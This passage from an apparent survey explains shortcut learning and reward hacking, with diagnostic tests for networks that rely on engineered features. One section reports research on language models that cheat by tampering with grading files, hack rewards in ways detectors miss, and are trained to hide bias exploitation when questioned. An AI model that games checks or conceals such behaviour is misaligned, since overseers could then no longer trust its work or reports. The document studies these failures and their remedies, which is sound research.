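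The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, so each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

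A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic, and only half the time, it averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that once random policies are allowed, any proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

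Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost no realistic reward could meet this standard. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that come up under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking means that optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speeds correlated with shorter commutes when cars drove as people do. The correlation no longer held when the researchers trained a policy to maximise average speed.

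Under this definition, reward hacking looks much like a shortcut, since a correlation holds in one set of cases and fails in another. But in reward hacking, training itself produces the cases where the correlation fails.

"Reward hacking" has two common meanings, which *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task given in a prompt. A model might learn to flatter users because of a flawed reward without cheating on any stated task, and a model can learn to game tasks even when its training rewarded only correct outcomes. The comparison with shortcuts mostly concerns misspecified-reward exploitation.

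### Comparing the parts

| | Shortcut through an engineered feature | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Stands in for the task | An input, such as a cosine or a speed reading | The proxy reward |
| What training optimises | The loss on labelled examples | The proxy reward |
| Can that measure be right? | Yes, every label can be correct | No, it favours some unwanted behaviour |
| When the failure appears | When the data change | Often during training |
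| How the training measure scores the failure | Badly | Well |

The last row suggests that shortcut learning can be told from reward hacking by scoring the failing behaviour with the measure used in training. Suppose the question-answer matcher accepts a wrong sentence from a search engine because its cosine is high. Under the original labelling rule, that sentence gets a label of 0, so the matcher's loss is large. But flipping the Lego block is rewarded in every new scene, so new scenes alone would never reveal the problem.

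The remedies differ for the same reason. Adding wrong answers on the right subject to the training data would make the cosine less useful, so training would push the matcher to use the texts themselves. Adding more varied Lego scenes would do little, because flipping earns a reward in all of them, so the designers have to change the reward.

More training can also have opposite effects in the two cases. It sometimes lets an encoder match an engineered feature, but it can also lead to a reward hack. A hack may be hard to find, so a better training algorithm can find one that a worse algorithm misses. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

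The boundary between shortcut learning and reward hacking isn't perfectly sharp. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, and by that standard, pairing questions with random wrong answers is a specification error too. Driving planners that score well without images are a mixed case, because they rely on a speed supplied as input and are also scored on path error, which is a flawed measure of good driving.

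### Goal misgeneralisation

A closer match is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal when conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a simple video game. The policy earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the policy still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

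The reward was correct, just as the labels can be correct when a network learns a shortcut. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, and the difference appeared only when the levels changed. An agent that ran past the coin then scored badly on the original reward, so this failure belongs with shortcut learning in the table.

Langosco and colleagues expect policies to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. In one game, the policy earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

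A policy that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident, which makes success rates misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a trained policy got the coin in 59.1% of levels, while a baseline policy got it in 55.5%. The trained policy's small advantage could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

More varied training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the policy became much better at reaching it in new positions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for a policy to find them anywhere. But in a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese, policies kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese's position varied over a fairly large area. These results fit the earlier evidence that exceptions help most when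 a network can't memorise them.

The CoinRun policy isn't an exact match for a model that relies on an engineered feature. Nobody gave the policy its position as a separate input, and it could still dodge obstacles when it failed, whereas a text matcher has no comparable skill to retain. The robot that put pens in a holder is probably a closer match, since its joint readings tied its movements to the old table height.

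### Goals without intentions

Neither reward hacking nor goal misgeneralisation requires a model to intend anything. A "goal" here can be just a compact description of behaviour. The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues give compares two explanations of a sequence of actions τ. One is p_agt(τ), the average probability of those actions for policies that pursue some reward. The other is p_dev(τ), their average probability for policies of any kind. Goal misgeneralisation means that the test reward is low and, on average,

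p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

One test of this definition, on a small grid, compared how well a goal-directed explanation (p_agt) and one without a goal (p_dev) fit a policy's behavior. Lower values of −log p mean a better fit. For a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position, −log p_agt was 14.1 and −log p_dev was 30, so the goal-directed explanation fit much better. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved, the values were 72 and 69. The goal-directed explanation fit slightly worse, so the definition classes this failure as a loss of ability.

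The CoinRun system did not have one consistent goal. It consisted of a policy and a critic, which is a network that estimates future reward to guide the policy's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 tests in which it reached the wall.

### Reward models that learn to prefer long answers

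The two problems meet in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. Designers collect pairs of answers and record which answer in each pair people prefer. They train a reward model R on these pairs, then use RL to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the usual loss is

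m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻), L = −log σ(m)

This is the logistic loss from the cosine example with m as the margin, so here too a feature that produces large margins shrinks the gradient for everything else.

Length is one such feature. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three data sets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (automatically generated dialogues). They then used each reward model to train a language model. The last column shows how much of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length.

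| Data set | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after RL | Gain left at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 to 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 to 257 tokens | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 to 94 tokens | 27.2% |

In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores closely tracked length. Its training labels may have accurately recorded what people preferred, so the reward model had learned a shortcut. For the language model trained on those scores, this shortcut was a flaw in the reward, and exploiting it was reward hacking. Deng and Yang (2024) call this "data-induced reward hacking".

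Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 earns 0.5. They used language models to simulate human judges, who compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. The length formula won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%, so they offered almost no advantage over counting tokens.

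Any preference the judges had for long answers can't fully explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on the length formula. Training for length seems to have improved the answers in other ways. The researchers suggest that a standard penalty for straying too far from the starting model discouraged padding and encouraged more descriptive answers.

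The reward models made low-confidence predictions on most training pairs. Their high-confidence predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have dominated their training.

Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, had mixed results. On Stack, the language model's answers became much shorter, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation with length hardly fell.

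### Newer remedies for reward models

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats reward hacking as shortcut learning in the reward model. Its method, PRISM, measures suspected shortcuts such as length and flattery, then adds penalties to the training loss. One penalty is the squared correlation between the reward and each shortcut across a batch of examples. Like the bias-only models for sentence pairs, PRISM uses engineered features to keep a network from relying on those features.

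PRISM reduced the correlations with length, tone and flattery to nearly zero on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, and averaged 71.0%, slightly above the next best model's 70.1%. But on the hardest pairs, where style favours the worse answer, it chose correctly only 46.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the correlations therefore didn't make the model good at judging content.

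In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) rewrite the preferred answer in each training pair to remove surface features such as formatting and padding while keeping its content. If the rewrite changes the reward a lot, they give that pair less weight in training. This raised accuracy on the hardest RM-Bench pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed.

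When Liu and colleagues measured each pair's sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy on the hardest pairs fell to 38.5%. The reward model hadn't yet formed its shortcuts, so they couldn't use the early measurements to identify the pairs that would later encourage them.

### Recent experiments with language models

Coding tasks make reward hacking easier to measure, because researchers can check both whether a program passes the tests and whether it works. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic puzzle in which a model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and checked it. They counted a response as hacking if it passed the check without solving the original puzzle.

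When researchers trained eight models with RL alone, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, but they remained in the data because they passed the check used to filter it. After this fine-tuning, RL taught several of the models to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated.

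That is fewer than 200 cheating examples, whereas Shah and colleagues' networks didn't learn the better rule even from a larger share of exceptions. In RL, rare behaviour can become more common because the model's own attempts become its training data. A working cheat earns the reward every time, unlike an honest attempt, which earns it only when the model finds the answer.

Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, cheated about 19% of the time when 5% of the examples contained cheating, and roughly half the time when 10% or 20% did. Some models solved fewer puzzles as cheating increased. This goes further than undertraining, because these models lost an ability they already had. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming benchmarks that weren't part of the training.

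Reward hacking can also lead to misbehaviour outside the tasks where a model learned it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) followed up a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack rewards in coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. The Anthropic researchers found that preventing the hacking and varying the safety training more both helped. Telling the model during training that the hacking was acceptable stopped the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to hack. The engineered-feature cases show no similar spread.

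Larger models and better training algorithms don't seem to solve reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that it persisted in models with up to 14 billion weights, despite changed prompts and more precise assignment of credit to individual actions. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2020 that better algorithms would make correct specifications more important.

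Penalising detected hacking can push a model towards hacks that the detector misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found high rates of undetectable hacking after training that penalised detected cases or filtered them out. This makes sense for penalties because they make the detector part of the reward, so the model can exploit it too. The paper's alternative method lets the model learn to hack but confines that learning to a removable part of the network. With that part removed, the model hacked less than with any other method tested and did the intended tasks better than before training.

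A signal from inside the model may also help. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used such a signal of shortcut behaviour to adjust how strongly RL reinforced each response. This substantially reduced hacking, restored much of the models' coding performance, and did no noticeable harm in tasks with no way to cheat.

Designers can also make the reward harder to exploit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a setup that tested each submitted program in a separate environment, so that changes the model made to its own environment couldn't affect the grading. The setup also removed records that might reveal the reference solution. A second model reviewed programs that passed, and successful hacks received no reward.

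Some recent models seem to respond to what they have learned about graders. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on documents describing about 50 biases of reward models. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of those biases. The model began exploiting the remaining five as well, presumably by applying what it had learned from the documents. The researchers later trained it to hide this behaviour when questioned.

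*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested whether ordinary reward hacking has a similar effect. It compared how much models changed their behaviour based on beliefs about what a grader favours with how much they changed it based on beliefs about what another authority, such as the user, favours. Two models gave more weight to the grader after training that taught them to hack rewards, and the increase was much larger for gpt-oss-120b than for Kimi K2.5. This suggests that reward-hacking training can make models more sensitive to graders in general, but it doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake. Reward hacking also doesn't require beliefs about graders, since a policy can learn to write long answers simply because its reward model scores them highly.

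## How to test whether a network relies on an engineered feature

A reward model that gives long answers higher scores and a text matcher that relies on cosine similarity can both do well on an ordinary test. Six further tests can reveal this reliance. The example is the question-answer matcher from the first section, and all its numbers are invented.

### Six tests on the cosine matcher

The matcher's final layer computes w · h + k c + b, where h is the encoder's representation of the two texts and c is the fixed cosine. Its designers trained it to tell right answers from random sentences, and their ordinary test set contains equal numbers of each. They also collected conflict pairs, in which the cosine is high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. Half of these are wrong answers on the question's subject, and half are right answers that use very different words from the question.

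| Network | Ordinary pairs | Conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 94% | 21% |
| Cosine only | 91% | 0% |
| Full network, blank texts | 90% | 2% |
| Full network, shuffled cosines | 57% | 53% |
| Full network, constant cosine, new cut-off | 63% | 56% |
| Network trained without the cosine | 84% | 70% |
| Full network's encoder, new final layer, no cosine | 66% | 58% |
| Encoder trained without the cosine, new final layer | 83% | 73% |

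**1. Feature-only baseline.** A model given only the cosine scores 91% on ordinary pairs, so the full network's 94% is weak evidence that it understands the texts. The baseline doesn't show how the full network reaches its score. Even a low baseline score wouldn't rule out a problem, because the cosine could still mislead the network in combination with another signal.

**2. Blanking the raw inputs.** The designers give the encoder empty texts but keep the cosine of the original texts. Accuracy falls by only four points, so the network can get most ordinary pairs right without the texts. It may still use the texts when it has them. An average score can also hide important failures. When researchers blanked a driving planner's cameras, collisions rose much more than path error.

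A third test changes the feature and keeps the raw inputs. Shuffling the cosines among ordinary pairs of texts lowers accuracy from 94% to 57%, so the network's predictions depend heavily on the cosine it receives. The test can't show how often a real pair of texts would produce a misleading cosine.

**4. Scoring cases where the feature is wrong or missing.** HANS tests reliance on word overlap this way. The full network gets 21% of the conflict pairs right, which is direct evidence that it fails on real texts. That score alone doesn't show that the cosine caused the failure, because the pairs might be hard for any network. The designers should also check the labels, since a search for wrong answers on the right subject will sometimes return a correct one.

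A missing cosine needs a separate check. If the embedding table lacks the words in a text, the software might set the cosine to 0, a value that usually accompanied wrong answers in training. The matcher would then reject nearly every sentence and score about 50%. Because the final layer is linear, giving every pair the same cosine only shifts all the outputs by the same amount. Choosing a new cut-off corrects for that shift, and the resulting score of 63% measures what the network gets from the texts.

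**5. Compare with a network trained without the feature.** The network trained without the cosine scores 70% on the conflict pairs, so they aren't impossibly hard. Adding the cosine raised the score on ordinary pairs by 10 points but lowered it by 49 on conflict pairs. The designers should train each version several times, because results can vary between runs. The same kind of comparison also showed the damage from complete place-name dictionaries, and the "Chanderpaul" error would have been hard to explain without it.

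Removing an input from a trained network cannot replace this comparison. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* describes a task in which small networks received many irrelevant inputs and stayed near 50% accuracy on the hardest cases. Freezing the weights on those inputs during training raised accuracy to 68–71%, but masking the same inputs after normal training left it near 50%.

**6. Removing the feature and retraining only the final layer.** The designers freeze the encoder and fit a new final layer on a small set of pairs in which the cosine doesn't predict the label. The encoder trained with the cosine then reaches 58% on conflict pairs, against 73% for the one trained without it, so it is evidently worse for this purpose. If both had reached 73%, the problem would have been in the old final layer. A low score doesn't prove that the encoder lacks the information, because a more complex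 layer might still extract it.

### Impossible inputs and divided credit

The main problem with these tests is that the cosine is computed from the texts, so shuffling it can pair a question and its answer with a cosine that those two texts could never have. In this matcher the effect is still easy to interpret, because changing c by 0.5 always changes the score by 0.5k. If the cosine fed into several more layers, the network could respond almost arbitrarily to an impossible combination, because training never constrained that response.

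A false speed reading is less strange than a false cosine because a car can pass the same spot at many speeds. But if the planner receives several frames, a false speed is also inconsistent with the images.

Blanking out a feature may not remove its signal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. They point out that a network may treat a black top half as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

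Importance scores, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, have the same problem. Suppose a matcher's score is 4c, where c is the cosine, so it ignores h. Shapley values, a common importance score, add the inputs in every possible order and average how much each one changes the prediction. One version, which fills in missing inputs with values from random other pairs, gives the cosine all the credit.

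Another version fills in missing inputs with values consistent with the inputs present. Adding the cosine after the texts changes nothing, because the texts determine it, and adding the texts after the cosine also changes nothing. This version therefore gives each half the credit, even though the network is the same.

Changing the texts themselves is safer. For the question "When did the museum open?", the sentences "The museum opened in 1912" and "The museum opened to large crowds" might have nearly the same cosine, but only the first answers the question. If the matcher gives them nearly the same score, it is failing to distinguish the answer from the non-answer. This test no longer isolates the cosine from overlap that the encoder detects itself, but its inputs are real.

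Changing one feature at a time can also miss redundant shortcuts. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added cues, such as a coloured corner patch. Randomising one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five training runs, while measuring changes in the network's score revealed all eight. Test designers should therefore record scores as well as answers.

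### Two features that always agree

Sometimes designers want to know which of two features a network would choose if the training data gave it no reason to prefer either. They can find out with a conflict grid. For the matcher, they would train on only two of the four possible combinations and test on the others:

| | Answers the question | Doesn't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine | Training, label 1 | Test |
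| Low cosine | Test | Training, label 0 |

The rules "has a high cosine similarity" and "answers the question" both fit every training label, so testing the network on examples where the two rules disagree shows which one it learned. For example, a language model fine-tuned to separate Spanish code from English prose may learn to separate the languages instead, and classify Spanish prose as code.

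The network's score z is the log-odds of "yes", log(p / (1 − p)), so it can measure how strongly the network favours the cosine. Suppose the average score is 2.5 for wrong answers with a high cosine and −1.5 for right answers with a low cosine. The network favours the cosine by 2.5 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, or 2.0 on average. Averaging the two cancels any general tendency to output "yes", which would raise the first number and lower the second by the same amount.

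With many features, designers can test every pair and use the results to fit one strength score to each feature, much as chess ratings summarise the results of games. The ranking applies only to the training method used, because fine-tuning a whole language model and fitting a linear classifier to its frozen representations can favour different features. Swapping which values of the two features occur together in training can also change which feature the network favours, so designers should test both arrangements.

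A conflict grid measures a network's preference under the worst conditions, because the training data contain no exceptions. It doesn't show what the network would do if it were trained on data with a realistic number of exceptions.

### A poor representation or a poor final layer

Researchers disagree about whether a network that relies on a shortcut has failed to learn the underlying task, or has learned it but gives it too little weight in the final layer. The answer determines how much work it takes to fix the network.

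Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a network's reliance on a shortcut often comes from its final layer. One of their data sets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, was 74.9%.

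The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new final layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, while accuracy weighted towards the common combinations fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In a task of recognising blond hair, where gender was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

Even a network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird had learned to tell the birds themselves apart. It scored only 38.4% in its worst group on ordinary test images, but about 94% on images with plain grey backgrounds.

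Much of these encoders' ability to recognise birds came from pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a final layer to a pretrained encoder that had never been trained on Waterbirds (*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, 2022). The resulting model reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 92.9% for the same encoder after training on Waterbirds. Networks trained from random weights weren't competitive on Waterbirds or on a satellite-image task.

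Designers who retrain a final layer should therefore also retrain one on the encoder as it was before training on their task. If the matcher's original encoder already reached 57% on the conflict pairs, the 58% after training with the cosine would mean that the encoder had learned almost nothing useful for those pairs from that training.

Pretrained encoders may do better than networks trained from scratch because they already have useful features when the shortcut weakens the training signal, so fine-tuning only has to preserve them. In Alavi's experiments, a cat-and-dog network trained from scratch with four added cues, each right 95% of the time, scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% in its worst group. Retraining the final layer on images with randomised cues raised worst-group accuracy to only 19.0%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%. For a pretrained bird classifier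 with two shortcuts, the same two methods gave 95.7% and 98.2%. The tasks also differed in other ways, including the number of shortcuts, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

But training from scratch doesn't always ruin the representation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks on pictures with an easy digit in the top half and a harder image below. The data set resembled one on which Shah and colleagues had found extreme simplicity bias. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new final layer could recover the harder feature almost completely. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. The shortcut seems to damage the encoder most when it has no exceptions and the intended feature is much harder to learn.

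LaBonte and Muthukumar call the assumption that networks learn both the intended feature and the shortcut, and merely weight them badly, "tenuous". In their XOR result, a network trained from scratch doesn't develop the harder feature. *Freeze then Train* (2022) reports that ordinary training helps later retraining of the final layer if the intended feature is less noisy than the shortcut, and harms it if the intended feature is noisier.

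In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) trained networks on images with hidden noise that revealed the label. The more a network's internal activity differed from that of a network trained on clean images, the less accurate a new linear layer on top of its encoder tended to be, so damage to an encoder varies in degree.

The data used to train the new layer also matter. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains came mainly from better group balance. Retraining on data with the same imbalance as the original training set brought no improvement. If the matcher's designers used random wrong answers again, the new layer could rely on any text similarity the encoder had learned to detect, even without the cosine.

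A network may still rely on a shortcut after its worst-group score improves. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied skin images in which coloured patches appeared beside many harmless growths but no cancers. Retraining the final layer raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on harmless growths without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some units that the new layer used responded to the growth when it was alone and to the patch when one was present. This finding relies on activation maps, which Le and colleagues warn may be inaccurate.

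Shortcuts can also enter well before the final layer. *SpurAudio* (2026), a test of sound classifiers, found that misleading background noise lowered accuracy even when classification used the first layer's output. An engineered feature joined to the final layer is easier to deal with because deleting its weight completely removes its direct route to the output. The designers then only have to test whether the encoder works well enough without it.

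### Recalibrating the scores

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained networks to detect pneumothorax, or air around a lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. They improved a network's results on misleading cases without retraining its encoder or final layer.

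They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC in the hip-fracture study. If two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative cases score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

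Kina and Petersen tested a standard network on two groups of images. In the first, the ill patients had drains and the healthy patients did not, and the network's AUROC was 0.995. In the second, the reverse was true, and its AUROC fell to 0.23. This is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the network usually rated healthy patients with drains as more likely to be ill than ill patients without them.

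Their remedy treats the drain as a source of miscalibration. A network's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 really are positive. If most training patients with drains have the disease, a calibrated network must give patients with drains higher scores. For a group in which a share π of the training cases are positive, a standard formula converts a score r to the score it would have if half the cases were positive:

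r′ = (r / π) / (r / π + (1 − r) / (1 − π))

Suppose 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without drains have the disease. An ill patient without a drain scores 0.4, below a healthy patient with a drain who scores 0.6. The formula changes these scores to 0.67 and 0.33, so the ill patient now ranks above the healthy one. Kina and Petersen had the same aim but fitted the correction for each group to validation data instead of using this formula directly.

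After recalibration, the AUROC was 0.73 on both groups of images. The correction keeps the order of scores among patients with drains and among patients without them, so it can't add information about the disease. If the original scores had depended only on the drain, the AUROC would have been about 0.5. The network had therefore learned something about the disease but gave too much weight to the drain.

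This result supports the view that the final layer was a large part of the problem, but it doesn't show that the encoder was undamaged. An AUROC of 0.73 may be well below what a network trained without the shortcut would reach. The encoder had also been pretrained on ImageNet, and the test set had only 100 images. Using the method also requires knowing whether each patient has a drain.

The correction can also go too far. For MedSigLIP, a frozen encoder pretrained on medical images, the correction raised AUROC on the misleading images from 0.57 to 0.87 but lowered it on the others from 0.89 to 0.76.

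### Finding features worth testing

Designers with hundreds of inputs can't run six tests on each one. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) narrowed down which inputs to test in systems that classify encrypted internet traffic, for example by the app that produced it. They ranked packet header fields by adjusted mutual information, which measures how much a field reveals about the label beyond what chance would produce. IP addresses and port numbers ranked highly in all three tasks.

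People still have to judge what each field means, because a field can rank high without being a shortcut. Two fields could also reveal the label together even if neither did alone, like the two numbers in the XOR task. So Wang and colleagues' claim that a shortcut must have at least some dependence on the label doesn't quite hold for single fields.

They also checked whether each field's distribution changed with network conditions. The TCP window size, which is how much data a device is ready to receive, had very different distributions on a fast, stable network and a slow, unreliable one. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the difference was 2.36 for window size and 0.06 for packet length. This check can reveal an unstable feature before anyone trains a model.

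The researchers then hid suspicious fields and measured accuracy. On one set of traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), a pretrained network called NetMamba scored 88.5% with every field visible. Its accuracy fell to 83.1% when they replaced addresses and ports with zeros, and to 78.2% when they randomised them. Random values add noise as well as hiding information, so the size of a drop depends partly on how researchers hide the feature.

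Models also differ in how much they rely on the same feature. On another VPN data set, zeroing the numbers that track the order of packets lowered NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.7%, but a decision tree's only from 96.6% to 95.2%. Wang and colleagues had concluded from mutual information that these numbers weren't strong shortcuts in VPN traffic, but mutual information measures how closely a feature is linked to the label, so it can't show how much a particular model relies on that feature.

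### What training data cannot identify

No analysis of inputs and labels alone can determine which features will stay reliable. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this in general and gives a simple example. Two yes-or-no features, A and B, predict a label. The data come in equal parts from two sources, but nobody recorded which example came from which. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label under two explanations of the data.

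| Explanation | Source | A agrees | B agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is stable | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| A is stable | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| B is stable | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| B is stable | 2 | 70% | 85% |

Once the sources are mixed, A agrees with the label 75% of the time and B 85% under both explanations. In Lin and colleagues' example, the two features also make their errors independently. Each combination of A, B and the label is therefore as common under one explanation as under the other, so more data of the same kind would never show which is right.

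Experiments with coloured handwritten digits confirmed this. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one data set and its colour in the other. A method that had to infer the sources scored 67.2% on new data when shape was stable but only 17.8% when colour was. A method that was given the sources scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

Methods that find shortcuts without such information must therefore assume something, for example that the shortcut is the easier feature to learn. This assumption is often reasonable, but it would be wrong for a cosine that stayed reliable.

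Useful side information can be as simple as when or where someone collected each example. The matcher's designers could record how they chose each wrong answer. If the cosine agrees with the label for 95% of pairs with random sentences but only 60% of pairs from a search engine, its relationship to the label is unstable. But if every source used random sentences, that relationship would look stable.

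### Suppressing one shortcut at a time

Designers can also edit examples in ways that shouldn't change the label, such as replacing the background behind a bird. Training on the edited examples discourages the network from using the background. If the network has several shortcuts, though, correcting one can make the network perform worse on some cases, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect.

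Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model that weights each feature's vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the feature is right. In an invented example, what the matcher has learned about the texts' meaning is right 75% of the time, the cosine 90% and sentence length 80%, so their weights are 1.10, 2.20 and 1.39.

When only length favors the wrong answer, the total for the correct answer is 1.10 + 2.20 − 1.39 = 1.91, so the matcher is right. If the designers stop it from using the cosine, the total becomes 1.10 − 1.39 = −0.29, and it is wrong. Length still contributes −1.39, but the matcher seems to rely on it more because the cosine, which happened to favor the correct answer, no longer offsets it.

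When both shortcuts mislead, the total still improves from −2.49 to −0.29. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy in other groups.

Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and 98.2% with both randomised.

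The effect was much larger in the cat-and-dog pictures with eight cues. Randomising four of the cues lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. After each fix, designers should therefore retest every combination of misleading features, not just the features they fixed.

Edited examples with wrong labels can undo much of the benefit. In the bird experiment with only the background randomised, Alavi swapped the bird for one of the other class in 5% of the edited images but kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The matcher's designers would face the same risk if they used a language model to write wrong but on-topic answers, because some of them might actually answer the question.
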